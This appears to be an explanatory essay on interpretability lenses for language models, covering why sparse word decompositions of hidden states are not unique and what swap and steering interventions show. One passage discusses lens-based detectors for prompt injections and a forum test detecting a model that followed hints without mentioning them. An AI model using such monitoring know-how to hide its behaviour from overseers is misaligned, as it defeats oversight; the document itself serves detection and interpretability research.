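Researchers often want to write a hidden state as a weighted sum of tokens' lens vectors, such as two parts "spider" and one part "legs". Even if theory and data together determine exactly one lens vector for every token, a different weighted sum may give the same state.

Write $D$ for the $d \times V$ matrix whose columns are the lens vectors $v_1, \dots, v_V$. The inner products $D^\top h$ are the tokens' scores, leaving out normalisation and any bias, and each token has only one score. To decompose the state, we look instead for coefficients $c$ with

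$$Dc = h.$$

These are $d$ equations in $V$ unknowns. If the lens vectors span the space, the solutions have $V - d$ free dimensions, which is 124,160 for LLaMA-3-8B.

Suppose a two-dimensional model has three tokens, with lens vectors $(1,0)$ for "web", $(0,1)$ for "legs" and $(1,1)$ for "spider". The state $(2,2)$ is then twice the "spider" vector, but it is also twice "web" plus twice "legs", the sum of all three vectors, or three times "spider" minus "web" and "legs". Whichever sum we choose, the state scores 2 for "web", 2 for "legs" and 4 for "spider".

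Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this for the Jacobian lens, so they restrict the sums to a few lens vectors at a time, with no negative coefficients.

### A union of cones

For a fixed set of $k$ tokens, the non-negative combinations of their lens vectors form a cone. With two tokens, the cone is the wedge of a plane between two rays, and with three it is a solid corner that extends forever. Each choice of $k$ tokens gives one cone, and Gurnee and colleagues call the union of these cones the J-space. The J-space is not a vector space, because the sum of two states in it may need up to $2k$ tokens. In the spider example, the J-space for $k = 1$ is three rays, and for $k = 2$ it is the whole quarter-plane between "web" and "legs".

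The point of the J-space nearest to a hidden state is the state's J-space component, and what is left over is the remainder. (The formal definition in their appendix replaces each cone by the full span of its $k$ vectors, although the text there still speaks of cones. A span also contains the negative of the "cat" vector, so the two definitions can give different components.)

To find the nearest point exactly when choosing 25 tokens from 150,000, we would have to compare about $10^{104}$ sets. Gurnee and colleagues instead use gradient pursuit, a greedy method that starts with no tokens and repeatedly adds the one whose lens vector best matches the current remainder. After each addition, it adjusts the coefficients of all chosen tokens in the direction that reduces the error fastest. A greedy method can miss the nearest point, so the words it returns may differ from the best ones even when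 the best ones are unique.

To decide how many words to allow, Gurnee and colleagues kept adding lens vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a control set of random directions did. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, they reached that point almost immediately in the first third of the layers and after a median of about 25 vectors in the middle layers. The reconstruction then accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance in excess of the control. Ostrow and colleagues consider this small share consistent with their theory.

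The control matters because a large set of vectors can match anything a little. If we drew 150,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the 25 that best matched a given state would account for about 9 per cent of its squared length, and the best 16 for about 6 per cent. Gurnee and colleagues also decomposed concept vectors, which are average states before the model answers "Tell me about" some concept, minus a baseline. With $k = 16$, the median share was 6 to 7 per cent, without subtracting a control. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face site, gives 10 to 15 per cent for probes that detect intermediate concepts. The comparison with random directions is rough because Anthropic has not published the width of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and lens vectors are not spread at random. Still, a share of this size is poor evidence by itself that the words describe the concept, so the case for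 them depends on interventions.

### Why the words differ from the top-scoring tokens

A more common way to read a hidden state is to list the tokens with the highest scores. Suppose that the lens vectors for "cat" and "kitten" have length one and a cosine of 0.8, that the one for "Paris" is orthogonal to both, and that

$$h = 2\,v_{\text{cat}} + v_{\text{Paris}}.$$

The scores are 2 for "cat", 1.6 for "kitten" and 1 for "Paris", so the two top-scoring tokens are "cat" and "kitten". Gradient pursuit also picks "cat" first, but after it subtracts $2\,v_{\text{cat}}$, the remainder has no component along $v_{\text{kitten}}$, so it picks "Paris" second.

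A token's score depends only on its own lens vector, while its coefficient depends on which other tokens are in the sum. For $h = v_{\text{cat}} + v_{\text{kitten}}$, the coefficient of "cat" is 1 if both words are available and 1.8 if "cat" is the only one. Doubling the length of a token's lens vector doubles its score and halves its coefficient.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) interprets directions with both methods and lists the lowest-scoring tokens as well as the highest. The lowest scores show what words a direction counts against, which a non-negative sum can't express directly.

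A token may score high even when the model isn't representing that word in particular. After Claude read only the word "shark", Gurnee and colleagues found "whale", "fish" and "submarine" among the top tokens. When the model read a list of 80 words from one category, nearly all of them reached the top 25 at some middle layer within the first few items, including words it had not read yet. For unrelated words, only about six did. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represents the category through the lens vectors of its members. A simpler possibility is that all the animals' lens vectors share a large component, so a state with that component raises all their scores at once, whether or not the model represents any particular animal.

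### Spark and coherence

If the spark of $D$, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, is greater than $2k$, then no state has two different descriptions with at most $k$ words each. Two such descriptions $c$ and $c'$ would give $D(c - c') = 0$, where $c - c'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, so $2k$ or fewer columns would be dependent. Conversely, if $2k$ columns are dependent, moving half of the terms in that dependence to the other side of the equation produces a state with two such descriptions, though some coefficients may be negative.

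Any $d + 1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions are linearly dependent, so for a width of 4,096 the spark is at most 4,097 and $k$ can be at most 2,048. Vectors in general position reach this limit, so a decomposition into 25 words would seem to be unique.

Word vectors are not in general position, however. As Marconato and colleagues discuss, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in many models. The lens vectors of a translator or a Jacobian lens are linear images of the unembedding's rows, so they inherit the pattern. If the first step is $\beta$ times the second, with $\beta > 0$, then

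$$v_{\text{easiest}} + \beta\,v_{\text{lucky}} = v_{\text{easy}} + \beta\,v_{\text{luckiest}}.$$

The same state has two descriptions, each using two words with positive coefficients, and they differ in which adjective is the superlative. In a trained model the steps are only roughly parallel, so one description would fit slightly better than the other.

Computing the spark of a large matrix is infeasible in general. A cruder condition uses the coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between two different lens vectors. Scale all lens vectors to length one and suppose that $m$ of them are dependent, with $\sum_i a_i v_i = 0$. Let $a_1$ be the largest coefficient in absolute value. Taking the inner product with $v_1$ gives

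$$|a_1| = \Big|\sum_{i \ne 1} a_i\, v_i \cdot v_1\Big| \le (m - 1)\,\mu\,|a_1|,$$

so $m \ge 1 + 1/\mu$. The spark is therefore at least $1 + 1/\mu$, and descriptions with $k$ words are unique whenever

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\Big).$$

For $k = 25$ this requires $\mu$ below about 0.0204, so the angle between every pair of lens vectors would have to be within about 1.2 degrees of a right angle.

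Could a real vocabulary satisfy this? *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) gives an identity that helps to answer the question. For $V$ vectors of length one, if $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $D$, the mean squared cosine between different vectors is

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^4 - V}{V(V - 1)}.$$

The squares $\sigma_i^2$ add up to $V$, and there are at most $d$ of them, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality $\sum_i \sigma_i^4 \ge V^2/d$. The largest cosine can't be smaller than the root mean square, which gives the Welch bound:

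$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{V - d}{d\,(V - 1)}}.$$

For 150,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, $\mu$ is at least about 0.0154, so the guarantee covers at most 32 words even if the vocabulary is arranged as evenly as possible. If the directions were random, the largest cosine among the 11 billion pairs would be about 0.10, and the guarantee would cover only five words.

A single pair of near-synonyms with a cosine of 0.5 reduces the guarantee to one word, because the formula gives $k < 1.5$. This bound can't be improved for this $\mu$. If $v_a$ and $v_b$ have a cosine of 0.5, then $v_a - v_b$ also has length one, and its cosines with $v_a$ and $v_b$ are 0.5 and $-0.5$. If this difference were a third token's lens vector, "a" alone and "b" plus the third token would describe the same state. Vocabularies contain many close pairs because they include the same word with and without capitals, in singular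 and plural, and in several languages. One direction that Gurnee and colleagues examined had "limits", "Limit", "lím" and "limit" among its top tokens.

### How similar lens vectors are in practice

Nobody seems to have published the largest or typical cosine between a language model's lens vectors. The closest measurements are indirect and come from Gurnee and colleagues, who report that the Jacobian lens's vectors occupy a small subspace in the early layers and spread over most of the residual stream from about a third of the way through the model. If the vectors filled only 400 dimensions, the Welch bound with $d = 400$ would put $\mu$ at 0.05 or more and limit the guarantee to at most 10 words.

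In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) computed all pairwise cosines among the lens vectors of 1,456 common words in each of 23 language models. They used these cosines to compare models, so their figures measure agreement between models rather than overlap within one. They also steered 19 models towards one word at a time by adding its lens vector to the hidden states. The resulting shifts in other words' log probabilities had a mean rank correlation of 0.70 with the shifts predicted from the lens vectors' inner products. Steering towards "dog" should therefore raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor".

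The value of $\mu$ depends on the component that all tokens share. In a model with separate input and output embeddings, adding the same vector to every lens vector leaves the softmax output unchanged, as it does for the rows of a direct map, but adding a large one pushes $\mu$ towards 1. Murphy and Brostow avoid this by subtracting the average lens vector before they compute cosines. The definition of the J-space includes no such step, so its cones, and the words that gradient pursuit finds, depend on a vector that doesn't affect the model's predictions. Cosines also depend on the coordinates of the hidden state, though normalisation limits the possible coordinate changes to rotations and uniform scaling.

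### How far the worst case matters

The coherence bound allows for the worst combination of words, in which all the overlaps add up with the same sign, but overlaps usually partly cancel. Suppose a state is the sum of 25 lens vectors with coefficients of 1, and all lens vectors point in random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The overlaps add a random error to each token's score, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{25/4096} = 0.078$. Among 150,000 tokens the largest error is about 0.35, while the 25 correct tokens score around 1. A greedy search would almost always find the right words, even though the worst-case guarantee for random directions covers at most five words.

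This is a good answer for 25 unrelated words with independent vectors, but it is less convincing for a language model, because the words active at one position are often related. For example, suppose the lens vectors for 80 animals have a cosine of 0.5 with one another because they share one common direction. If the hidden state points exactly along that direction, any 25 of the animals, with equal coefficients, account for 96 per cent of its squared length. There are about $4 \times 10^{20}$ ways to choose them, all equally good. If the state also has a small component in some other direction, that component determines which 25 animals appear.

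Requiring non-negative coefficients removes some of the ambiguity. In the spider example, the state $(1, 0)$ can be written as "web" or as "spider" minus "legs", and the requirement rules out the second. Only "web" remains because it lies on the edge of the cone formed by the three lens vectors. The state $(2, 2)$ lies inside the cone and still has several descriptions. If we subtract the average lens vector from every lens vector, the resulting vectors sum to zero, and their non-negative combinations fill the whole space they span. The cone then has no edge, so only the limit on the number of words can make a description unique. The 80 animals and the pair "easiest" and "lucky" show that both restrictions together can still fail.

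The choice between spelling variants or close synonyms probably doesn't matter to a reader, who learns the same thing from "cat" as from "kitten". Grouping such tokens and requiring uniqueness only for the groups would considerably lower the relevant coherence. From the 25 animals, a reader could also correctly conclude that the state is about animals, but not that it is about otters in particular.

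It is hard to decide how similar vectors must be to be treated as one group. "Soccer" and "rugby" may have similar lens vectors, and so may "Paris" and "London", but confusing the words in either pair would change the interpretation. *Physical-Support Confidence Sets for Highly Coherent Dictionaries* (2026) studies how well nearly parallel vectors can be told apart when they are known only approximately, as is the case for lens vectors estimated from a sample of prompts. It proves a limit on how precisely this can be done, which also holds when the group is part of a larger dictionary. More measurements help only if an error in the vectors' directions changes the average measurement in a way that other coefficients couldn't produce.

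### When most of the state is left over

The theorems about spark and coherence assume that $h = Dc$ holds exactly with $k$ words. In the Jacobian lens's decompositions, most of the variance is in the remainder, so the theorems don't apply, however small $\mu$ is. Results about learned dictionaries don't apply either. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that if a sufficiently sparse dictionary describes a set of inputs exactly, then no other equally efficient dictionary does. This theorem also requires an exact description, and it concerns the choice of vectors, which the vocabulary already fixes for a lens.

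The usual way to extend uniqueness to inexact descriptions is a stability bound. Take two descriptions $c$ and $c'$ of at most $k$ words, each of which reproduces $h$ with an error of length at most $\varepsilon$. Their difference has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, and for any such vector $x$

$$\|Dx\|^2 \ge \big(1 - (2k - 1)\mu\big)\,\|x\|^2.$$

Since $\|D(c - c')\| \le 2\varepsilon$, it follows that

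$$\|c - c'\| \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1 - (2k - 1)\mu}}.$$

Now suppose $h$ has length one and the words account for 10 per cent of its squared length. Then $\varepsilon$ is $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$, and the bound is at least 1.9 even if all lens vectors are orthogonal. The part of the state that the words describe has a length of only 0.32, so the two descriptions could satisfy the bound and still have nothing in common.

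The best words can still be well determined when the remainder is large. If the lens vectors were orthogonal, the best $k$ words would be those with the $k$ highest positive scores, and they would be unique unless two scores tied. Let $E(S)$ be the smallest squared error that a non-negative combination of the words in $S$ can reach. We would need to show that, for the best set $S$, $E(S')$ exceeds $E(S)$ by a clear margin for every other set $S'$ of the same size, except sets that only swap near-synonyms. The margin would also have to be larger than the changes in error caused by re-estimating the lens on other prompts or by small irrelevant changes in the state.

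Most of the 25 words are unlikely to have such a margin. If they were orthogonal and shared the 10 per cent equally, each would have a coefficient of 0.063. If the remainder pointed in a random direction, its best chance match among 150,000 lens vectors would have an inner product of about 0.066, so a typical word on the list would be no stronger than a chance match. The last few words are also barely better than a random direction, because the stopping rule keeps adding words until the next one is worse than that. Real coefficients are uneven, however, and the few largest may be well above the chance level.

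The remainder isn't random either. Gurnee and colleagues find that much of what lies outside the J-space concerns syntax and bookkeeping, and such features may overlap systematically with particular lens vectors. They had a similar problem with their template lens, which derives a vector for a whole word from the average hidden state before that word. The same few words kept appearing among its top readouts on transcripts where they seemed irrelevant, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest filtering those words out.

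A larger dictionary would leave less of the state unexplained. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues trained an "oracle lens" that proposes short phrases, converts each phrase to a vector and fits non-negative coefficients to the vectors. It explained 31 per cent of the variance on average, but this was measured after whitening, so it isn't directly comparable with the 10 per cent. But there are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ possible phrases of four tokens. If each had a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, the best ten would account for about a fifth of any state just because there are so many to choose from. Adding phrases improves the fit but also increases the number of different descriptions that fit about equally well.

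## What a unique map would still not show

Suppose that theory and data have settled every question so far. The lens has one matrix, each token has one lens vector, and a decomposition returns the same words in every run. A researcher applies this lens to the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and sees "spider" at a middle layer. To conclude that the model has worked out "spider" by this layer and uses it to answer, the researcher needs four claims:

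1. Theory and data determine the lens.
2. The lens predicts well on new text.
3. The model's later layers use the direction that the lens reads.
4. The token "spider" correctly names what this direction represents.

Uniqueness establishes only the first claim. The others need separate evidence, though some uses of a lens don't depend on all of them.

### What each use requires

| Use | What theory and data must determine |
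|---|---|
| Flagging unusual inputs from readouts | word probabilities at the hidden states the detector will meet |
| Raising one word against another | the difference between two lens vectors, including its part along directions in which the corpus never varies |
| Removing one word's direction | that word's own lens vector |
| Comparing words by angle | the lens vectors and an inner product |

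Removing the direction of a row $v$ from a hidden state $h$ replaces $h$ with $h - \frac{v \cdot h}{v \cdot v}\,v$, so the result depends on more than the readout. In a direct map, adding the same vector to every row leaves all word probabilities unchanged but changes what the formula removes. For example, if $v = (1, 0)$ and $h = (2, 0)$, removal leaves $(0, 0)$. If we add $(0, 1)$ to every row, $v$ becomes $(1, 1)$ and removal leaves $(1, -1)$.

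Detection is the use that requires the least of a learned map. To detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a model's input, Pettyjohn and colleagues followed a method from Belrose and colleagues. They decoded every layer on clean multiple-choice questions, fitted an outlier detector to the resulting sequences of predictions, and tested whether it flagged questions with an injection. On the five tasks where Belrose and colleagues had found near-perfect detection, the mean AUROC was 0.997. (AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a random attacked prompt a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.) On a 70-billion-parameter model and two tasks about science questions, the trained lens reached 0.80 and 0.67, compared with 0.68 and 0.56 for the logit lens.

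We can use such a detector without knowing which translator is right, because we can measure its reliability on known attacks whichever translator it uses. Two translators that agree on clean text may disagree on attacked prompts, because an attack can push hidden states outside the support of the clean data. This disagreement matters only if someone wants to use the words in the readout to explain an alarm.

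Any claim about detection should include a comparison with a word-based baseline, because a detector can be worth little if something simpler does as well. A forum comment describes a test of the Jacobian lens on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that followed hints without mentioning them. The commenter had registered the analysis in advance and knew which transcripts involved a hint. The lens scored 0.746 on held-out data, and a baseline that only weighted the words in the transcript scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin set beforehand. On control inputs with no hidden behaviour, the lens scored 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659. The commenter calls this chance, but if the scores are AUROCs, as seems likely, the interval excludes 0.5. The lens scored 0.620 after the commenter deleted the model's written reasoning, compared with 0.59 after deleting random passages of matching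 length. This is weak evidence that the lens finds something the text doesn't contain. The test says little about the lens in general, because it covers one model and one behaviour and is described only in a comment, not a full report.

### What good prediction shows

A lens can predict well on new text either because the model has already computed what the lens reads out or because the fitted map computes it. Researchers who train probes to read properties such as part of speech from hidden states have had this problem for years, and they use two checks that also apply to fitted lenses.

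Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019. A control task gives every word type a random label that it keeps wherever it occurs, and the researcher trains the same kind of probe as in the real task to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. If this kind of probe scores 97 per cent on parts of speech and 95 per cent on random labels, its success on parts of speech is poor evidence that the hidden states organise words by part of speech. For a lens, we could pair each current token with the model's average prediction after some other, randomly chosen token, then measure how closely the lens fits these false targets. A direct map should fit them better than a translator, which can only produce scores that the frozen unembedding allows.

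The other check replaces the trained network with one that has random weights. The random network's residual stream still carries the current token's embedding, so a linear map can often recover the token and predict the one that usually follows it. We can fit a lens to the random network's hidden states, with the trained model's predictions as the target. The lens's KL divergence from those predictions then measures how much of the fit needs only the input. A lens on the trained network should have a clearly lower divergence, especially at early layers, where the hidden state still consists largely of the current token's embedding.

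Neither check would reveal the problem with the fitted map in the "yes" and "no" model, where the first entry of the hidden state carries information about the output but no later layer uses it. The checks can show that the information was in the hidden state, but not whether the model used it.

The Jacobian lens, by contrast, predicts the next word badly, and its supporters don't think it has to predict well. An informal replication on GPT-2 shows why it matters which claim a test addresses. A self-described beginner computed Jacobian lenses for GPT-2 small and medium from 30 sequences, then compared them with the logit lens on 60 held-out prompts by the rank each lens gave to the model's own top next token. On GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank was in the thousands at early layers, while the logit lens stayed between 1 and 43. Refitting on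 150 sequences changed little. On GPT-2 medium, the Jacobian lens did better at one of 23 layers, with a rank of 220 against 221 out of about 50,000.

The code appears to have been sound. With the identity in place of the Jacobian, it reproduced the logit lens exactly, and its derivatives matched numerical ones to within one part in a million. The main result agrees with the original paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which the Jacobian lens also did worse at this task. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so there was little room for improvement. The replication didn't test whether the lens recovers unspoken intermediate concepts, and it included no interventions.

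A second measure, closer to the lens's purpose, compared the log probabilities that the two lenses gave to the tokens one to five places ahead. On GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens was worse by about 9 nats at every distance. On GPT-2 medium, the gap was smaller at every distance, though it grew from 5.0 nats at the nearest token to 7.3 at the furthest. The author takes this growth as a sign that scale makes things worse, despite the smaller gaps. Comparing the ranks of future tokens would have been fairer, because log probabilities penalize confident errors and the Jacobian lens has no fitted bias to correct its average prediction.

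The follow-up tests are more useful than the headline result. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence when computing the Jacobians lowered the average of the early layers' median ranks from 8,320 to 408. The lens still did worse than the other lens, but the change shows that a few unusual positions can strongly affect the average. Another commenter had suggested that token frequency explains part of what the lens displays. The author found a correlation of 0.66 between log frequency and a constant that the final normalisation adds to each token's score in both lenses. Subtracting this constant made both lenses much worse but did not change which was better. When the author kept only the largest 1 per cent of the Jacobian's entries, the lens did better than the other at 7 of 11 layers, but its top prediction across the 60 prompts was always one of nine common filler tokens. A lens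 can therefore score well on ranks by predicting a few common tokens regardless of the prompt.

Another group reproduced several of the original experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using Jacobians from only 25 prompts. Nobody seems to have run the intermediate-concept tests on GPT-2, so the lens could still fail on small models. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the structure they describe depends on model size.

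### Swapping one word for another

To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers intervene along it. Gurnee and colleagues mostly use a swap. For a source token $s$ and a target token $t$, they stack the two lens vectors into a matrix $V = [v_s \; v_t]$, compute the coordinates $c = V^\dagger h$ by least squares, exchange the two coordinates, and leave the rest of the state alone. The new state is

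$$h' = h - (c_s - c_t)(v_s - v_t).$$

So the state moves only along the difference between the two lens vectors. If these have the same length, working out $c_s - c_t$ gives

$$h' = h - 2\,\frac{(v_s - v_t)\cdot h}{\|v_s - v_t\|^2}\,(v_s - v_t),$$

which is a reflection, and the two tokens trade scores exactly. If the lengths differ, the size of the step depends on each vector separately.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When "Soccer" was replaced with "Rugby" at every position, the model said it had thought of rugby. The experiment covered fourteen categories, and the replacement was always an item outside the model's ten most likely answers. Such swaps brought the replacement into the top five outputs in 88 per cent of trials.

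Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether other directions that encode the same concept would work equally well. They split each concept vector from the "Tell me about" prompts into a sparse combination of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. Swaps along the sparse component succeeded in 59 per cent of trials, and swaps along the remainder in 5 per cent, although the remainder contains most of the vector's variance. When they repeated the remainder swaps while holding the relevant lens coordinates at their original values in every layer, the success rate fell to zero. The remainder's small effect therefore seems to depend on later layers writing the concept back into the lens directions.

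They rescaled all these changes to the same size. The sparse component has about a quarter of the concept vector's length, so matching the sizes enlarged it almost four times relative to the remainder. The experiment therefore shows that the sparse component has a much larger effect per unit of length, but not how much of the effect comes from each part at its natural size.

### Are these tests independent of the definition?

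The Jacobian lens gets its vectors from causal effects, so we should expect interventions along them to have causal effects. The question is how much of the 88 per cent this explains. Write $w$ for a token's unembedding row and $\bar{J}$ for the average Jacobian, so that the token's lens vector is $v = \bar{J}^\top w$. A small step $u$ in the hidden state changes the token's score, before normalisation and on average over the corpus, by

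$$w^\top \bar{J}u = v \cdot u.$$

For a step of a given length, this is largest when $u$ points along $v$ and zero when $u$ is orthogonal to $v$. The remainder of a concept vector is roughly orthogonal to the lens vectors the decomposition chose, which usually include the one for the concept's own name. So from the definition alone, we should expect lens vectors to be best at making the model say the word, the sparse component to come next, and the remainder to do very little.

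Gurnee and colleagues accept that some link to verbal report holds by construction. But the definition doesn't guarantee that an average over small steps also describes a large step in a particular prompt, or that the effect appears at the right moment. When the researchers added the "lightning" vector throughout the user's message and asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought, the model reported lightning at the point where its answer named the thought, not earlier in its reply.

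Better evidence comes from changes in outputs that are not used to define the lens vectors. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" on the prompt about legs, the answer changed from 8 to 6, although the lens vector for "ant" is defined using only the score of the word "ant". On 50 factual questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps moved the matching answer to first place in 70 per cent of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. In a rhyming couplet, replacing the planned rhyme "fight" with "light" also changed an earlier word in the line, turning "coming fight" into "morning light".

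One objection is that the vector for "ant" might contain some of the direction for "6", just as the vectors for "France" and "Paris" might share a general French component. Swapping in "ant" would then insert the answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the intermediate concept and the answer separately at different depths. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent of the model's depth, which suggests that later layers still had to compute the answer from the intermediate concept. In the reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B, however, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts, so the objection may hold for some facts but not others.

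The split between sparse component and remainder is also less sharp on these questions. The researchers derived a direction for each intermediate concept from average hidden states, without the lens, and split it as before. Across 90 prompts, swaps along the sparse component succeeded 61 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the lens vectors themselves and 28 per cent for the remainder. Holding the lens coordinates at their original values lowered the remainder's success rate to 6 per cent. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the remainder acts through the lens directions. But holding these coordinates fixed also keeps a full-strength "spider" signal in every later layer, which would compete with any "ant" signal in the remainder and could explain part of the drop.

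Their template lens gives a more independent comparison because it works from the average hidden state before a word and uses no derivatives. For single-token words, swaps along template directions worked slightly better than swaps along Jacobian lens vectors on one set of prompts and slightly worse on another. Since directions from two quite different procedures redirect the model about equally well, it is less likely that the swaps succeed only because of how the Jacobian lens is defined. The result also shows that a lens doesn't need a causal definition to find directions the model uses.

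Other comparisons favour the Jacobian lens by design. Removing its vector for an intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing the logit lens's or tuned lens's vector. This is roughly what we'd expect from vectors chosen for their effect on the output, just as we'd expect the tuned lens to be best at next-token prediction. Gurnee and colleagues also report that the model's feed-forward layers amplify Jacobian lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, and take this as a sign that many parts of the network read them. But $\bar{J}^\top w$ leans towards directions with large singular values, so some of the extra amplification follows from how the vectors are constructed.

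Belrose and colleagues separated the definition from the test more cleanly in 2023, because their lens learns from predictions alone. Their erasure experiment on Pythia 410M used causal basis extraction, which finds the direction that most influences the lens, then the most influential direction orthogonal to those already found, and so on. The rank correlation between a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model was 0.89. It could easily have been low, since the training objective doesn't involve interventions. The result supports the claim that the model uses these directions, but it doesn't support any claim about which words they represent, because the method doesn't attach words to them.

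### Readable but unused

A word can appear in the readout when the model doesn't need it for the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude eight short passages and, for each, several kinds of task that depend on the passage's language. On a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout at similar rates whatever the task. After they swapped "Spanish" for "French" across the question, the model named French as the language, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still noticed an inserted French sentence. We couldn't tell from the readout alone in which of these tasks the word mattered.

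The lens can also miss information that the model represents. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how many characters a line had, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to 65, but the same swap did not change the line breaks in the first task. The model must have had some representation of line length in both cases, but it appeared in the lens only when the model had to state a number in words.

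Pettyjohn and colleagues also found that a trained lens's readings can be a poor guide to the effects of intervening. They measured how often toxic words appeared in the lens's predictions at different components of an eight-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Then they subtracted a toxicity direction, derived from the unembedding, at those components and measured how toxic the generated text was. Among attention heads, the top five accounted for about 35 per cent of the toxic signal, and the strongest was the same across lens variants and training seeds. The lens showed the least toxicity in the outputs of the feed-forward layers, yet intervening there made the text less toxic than intervening anywhere else. Intervening on the inputs to those layers, where the lens showed a lot of toxicity, made the text more toxic.

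Across component types, the rankings by detected toxicity and by effect of intervention had a correlation of $-0.43$, but the study covers only six component types. If the correlation is over those six, as the description suggests, two random rankings would be at least this strongly correlated, positively or negatively, about 42 per cent of the time. The figure is therefore poor evidence that intervening is generally least effective where toxicity is easiest to detect. The contrast between feed-forward inputs and outputs is more informative and has a plausible explanation. The input is a normalised copy of the whole residual stream, so it shows toxicity from every earlier layer, while the output contains only what one layer adds.

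In another of their experiments, the readout did help them choose which layer to intervene on. For questions that depend on an unstated intermediate fact, they strengthened the model's answer by adding a vector for that fact to the residual stream. Adding it at a layer chosen with the trained lens gave 61 per cent of the best possible gain on the eight-billion-parameter model and 82 per cent on the 70-billion one, compared with 34 and 66 per cent at the final layer.

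### Different vectors with the same effect

Even when an intervention works, other directions might have worked as well. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that this is unavoidable for steering vectors because of the null space of the Jacobian $J$. In one version of their experiment with orthogonal vectors on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they tested only formality, politeness and humour, and scored the generated text with word-counting rules instead of classifiers. With ten random vectors per trait, the scores changed by an average of 0.080 standard deviations for Qwen and 0.100 for Llama, which they consider negligible.

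However, Venkatesh and Kurapath also steered with the orthogonal vectors alone, and these scored 95.6 to 101.5 per cent as high as the original steering vector. If the orthogonal vectors were in the null space of $J$, they should have had no effect. Either random directions make text formal, polite or funny as well as the extracted ones do, or the scores were close to their maximum whatever the researchers added, which would make all steering vectors look equivalent. Venkatesh and Kurapath mention such ceiling effects themselves.

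Their comparison of logits avoids the scoring rules, but the two interventions it compares differ in size. They divide the change in logits from adding an orthogonal vector as long as the steering vector $v$ by the change from replacing $v$ with a random vector of the same length. They report ratios from 0.49 to 0.90 and take values below 1 as support for equivalence. But the replacement moves the hidden state about $\sqrt{2}$ times as far as the addition, so if the model responded equally to all directions, the ratio would be about 0.71 even without a null space. The average of their six ratios is 0.70. When they repeated the test of generated text in four kinds of context, the differences ranged from 0.21 to 0.63 standard deviations, above the 0.2 they had treated as the limit for a negligible effect.

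The theory also needs a stronger condition than their proof states. The Jacobian depends on the prompt, so two steering vectors are equivalent on all prompts only if their difference is in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian. At the last layer of a model with RMSNorm, each hidden state $h$ is in the null space of its own Jacobian, because lengthening it doesn't change the logits. Each prompt's Jacobian therefore has a null direction, but the prompts may not share one.

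Part of the argument carries over to lens vectors. If $\bar{J}n = 0$, then $v \cdot n = w \cdot \bar{J}n = 0$, so $n$ is orthogonal to every token's lens vector. Steering along $v + n$ therefore has the same average first-order effect on every token's score as steering along $v$. The Jacobian lens is defined to give $v$, the shortest vector in this family, but a successful steering experiment doesn't show that the model represents the word with $v$ rather than $v + n$. Tests on individual prompts could narrow the family, because a direction whose effects cancel on average may still have a large effect on a single prompt.

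### Whether the token names the concept

The Jacobian lens defines its "China" vector as the direction that most disposes the model to say "China", which need not be the direction that represents the country. If the vector only made the model say the word, swapping the "France" vector for it would make the model complete "The capital of France is" with "China". Gurnee and colleagues found that the model answers with China's capital instead, and that the same swap also gives China's language and continent. This is good evidence that the vector represents the country, because several different computations use it that way.

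The result is less reliable across concepts. Gurnee and colleagues tried four groups of words (countries, months, animals and numbers) with four questions each. The swap put the matching answer first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. Countries worked best and number words worst, and most failures involved concepts whose lens vector had a low cosine with the hidden state before the swap. The model may calculate with small numbers in another part of the hidden state, or represent them in directions that differ from the lens vectors of number words. Either way, a reader looking for "three" in the lens could miss it even when the model was using that number.

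Names that span several tokens are a clearer case. The Jacobian lens has vectors for the fragments "tch" and "beeth" but none for Tchaikovsky or Beethoven. When asked the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". Swapping the vectors for the two fragments didn't change this answer, but swapping the composers' template directions changed it to "German". A fragment such as "black" may be part of "blackmail" in one transcript and a colour in another, and the reader has to guess which from context.

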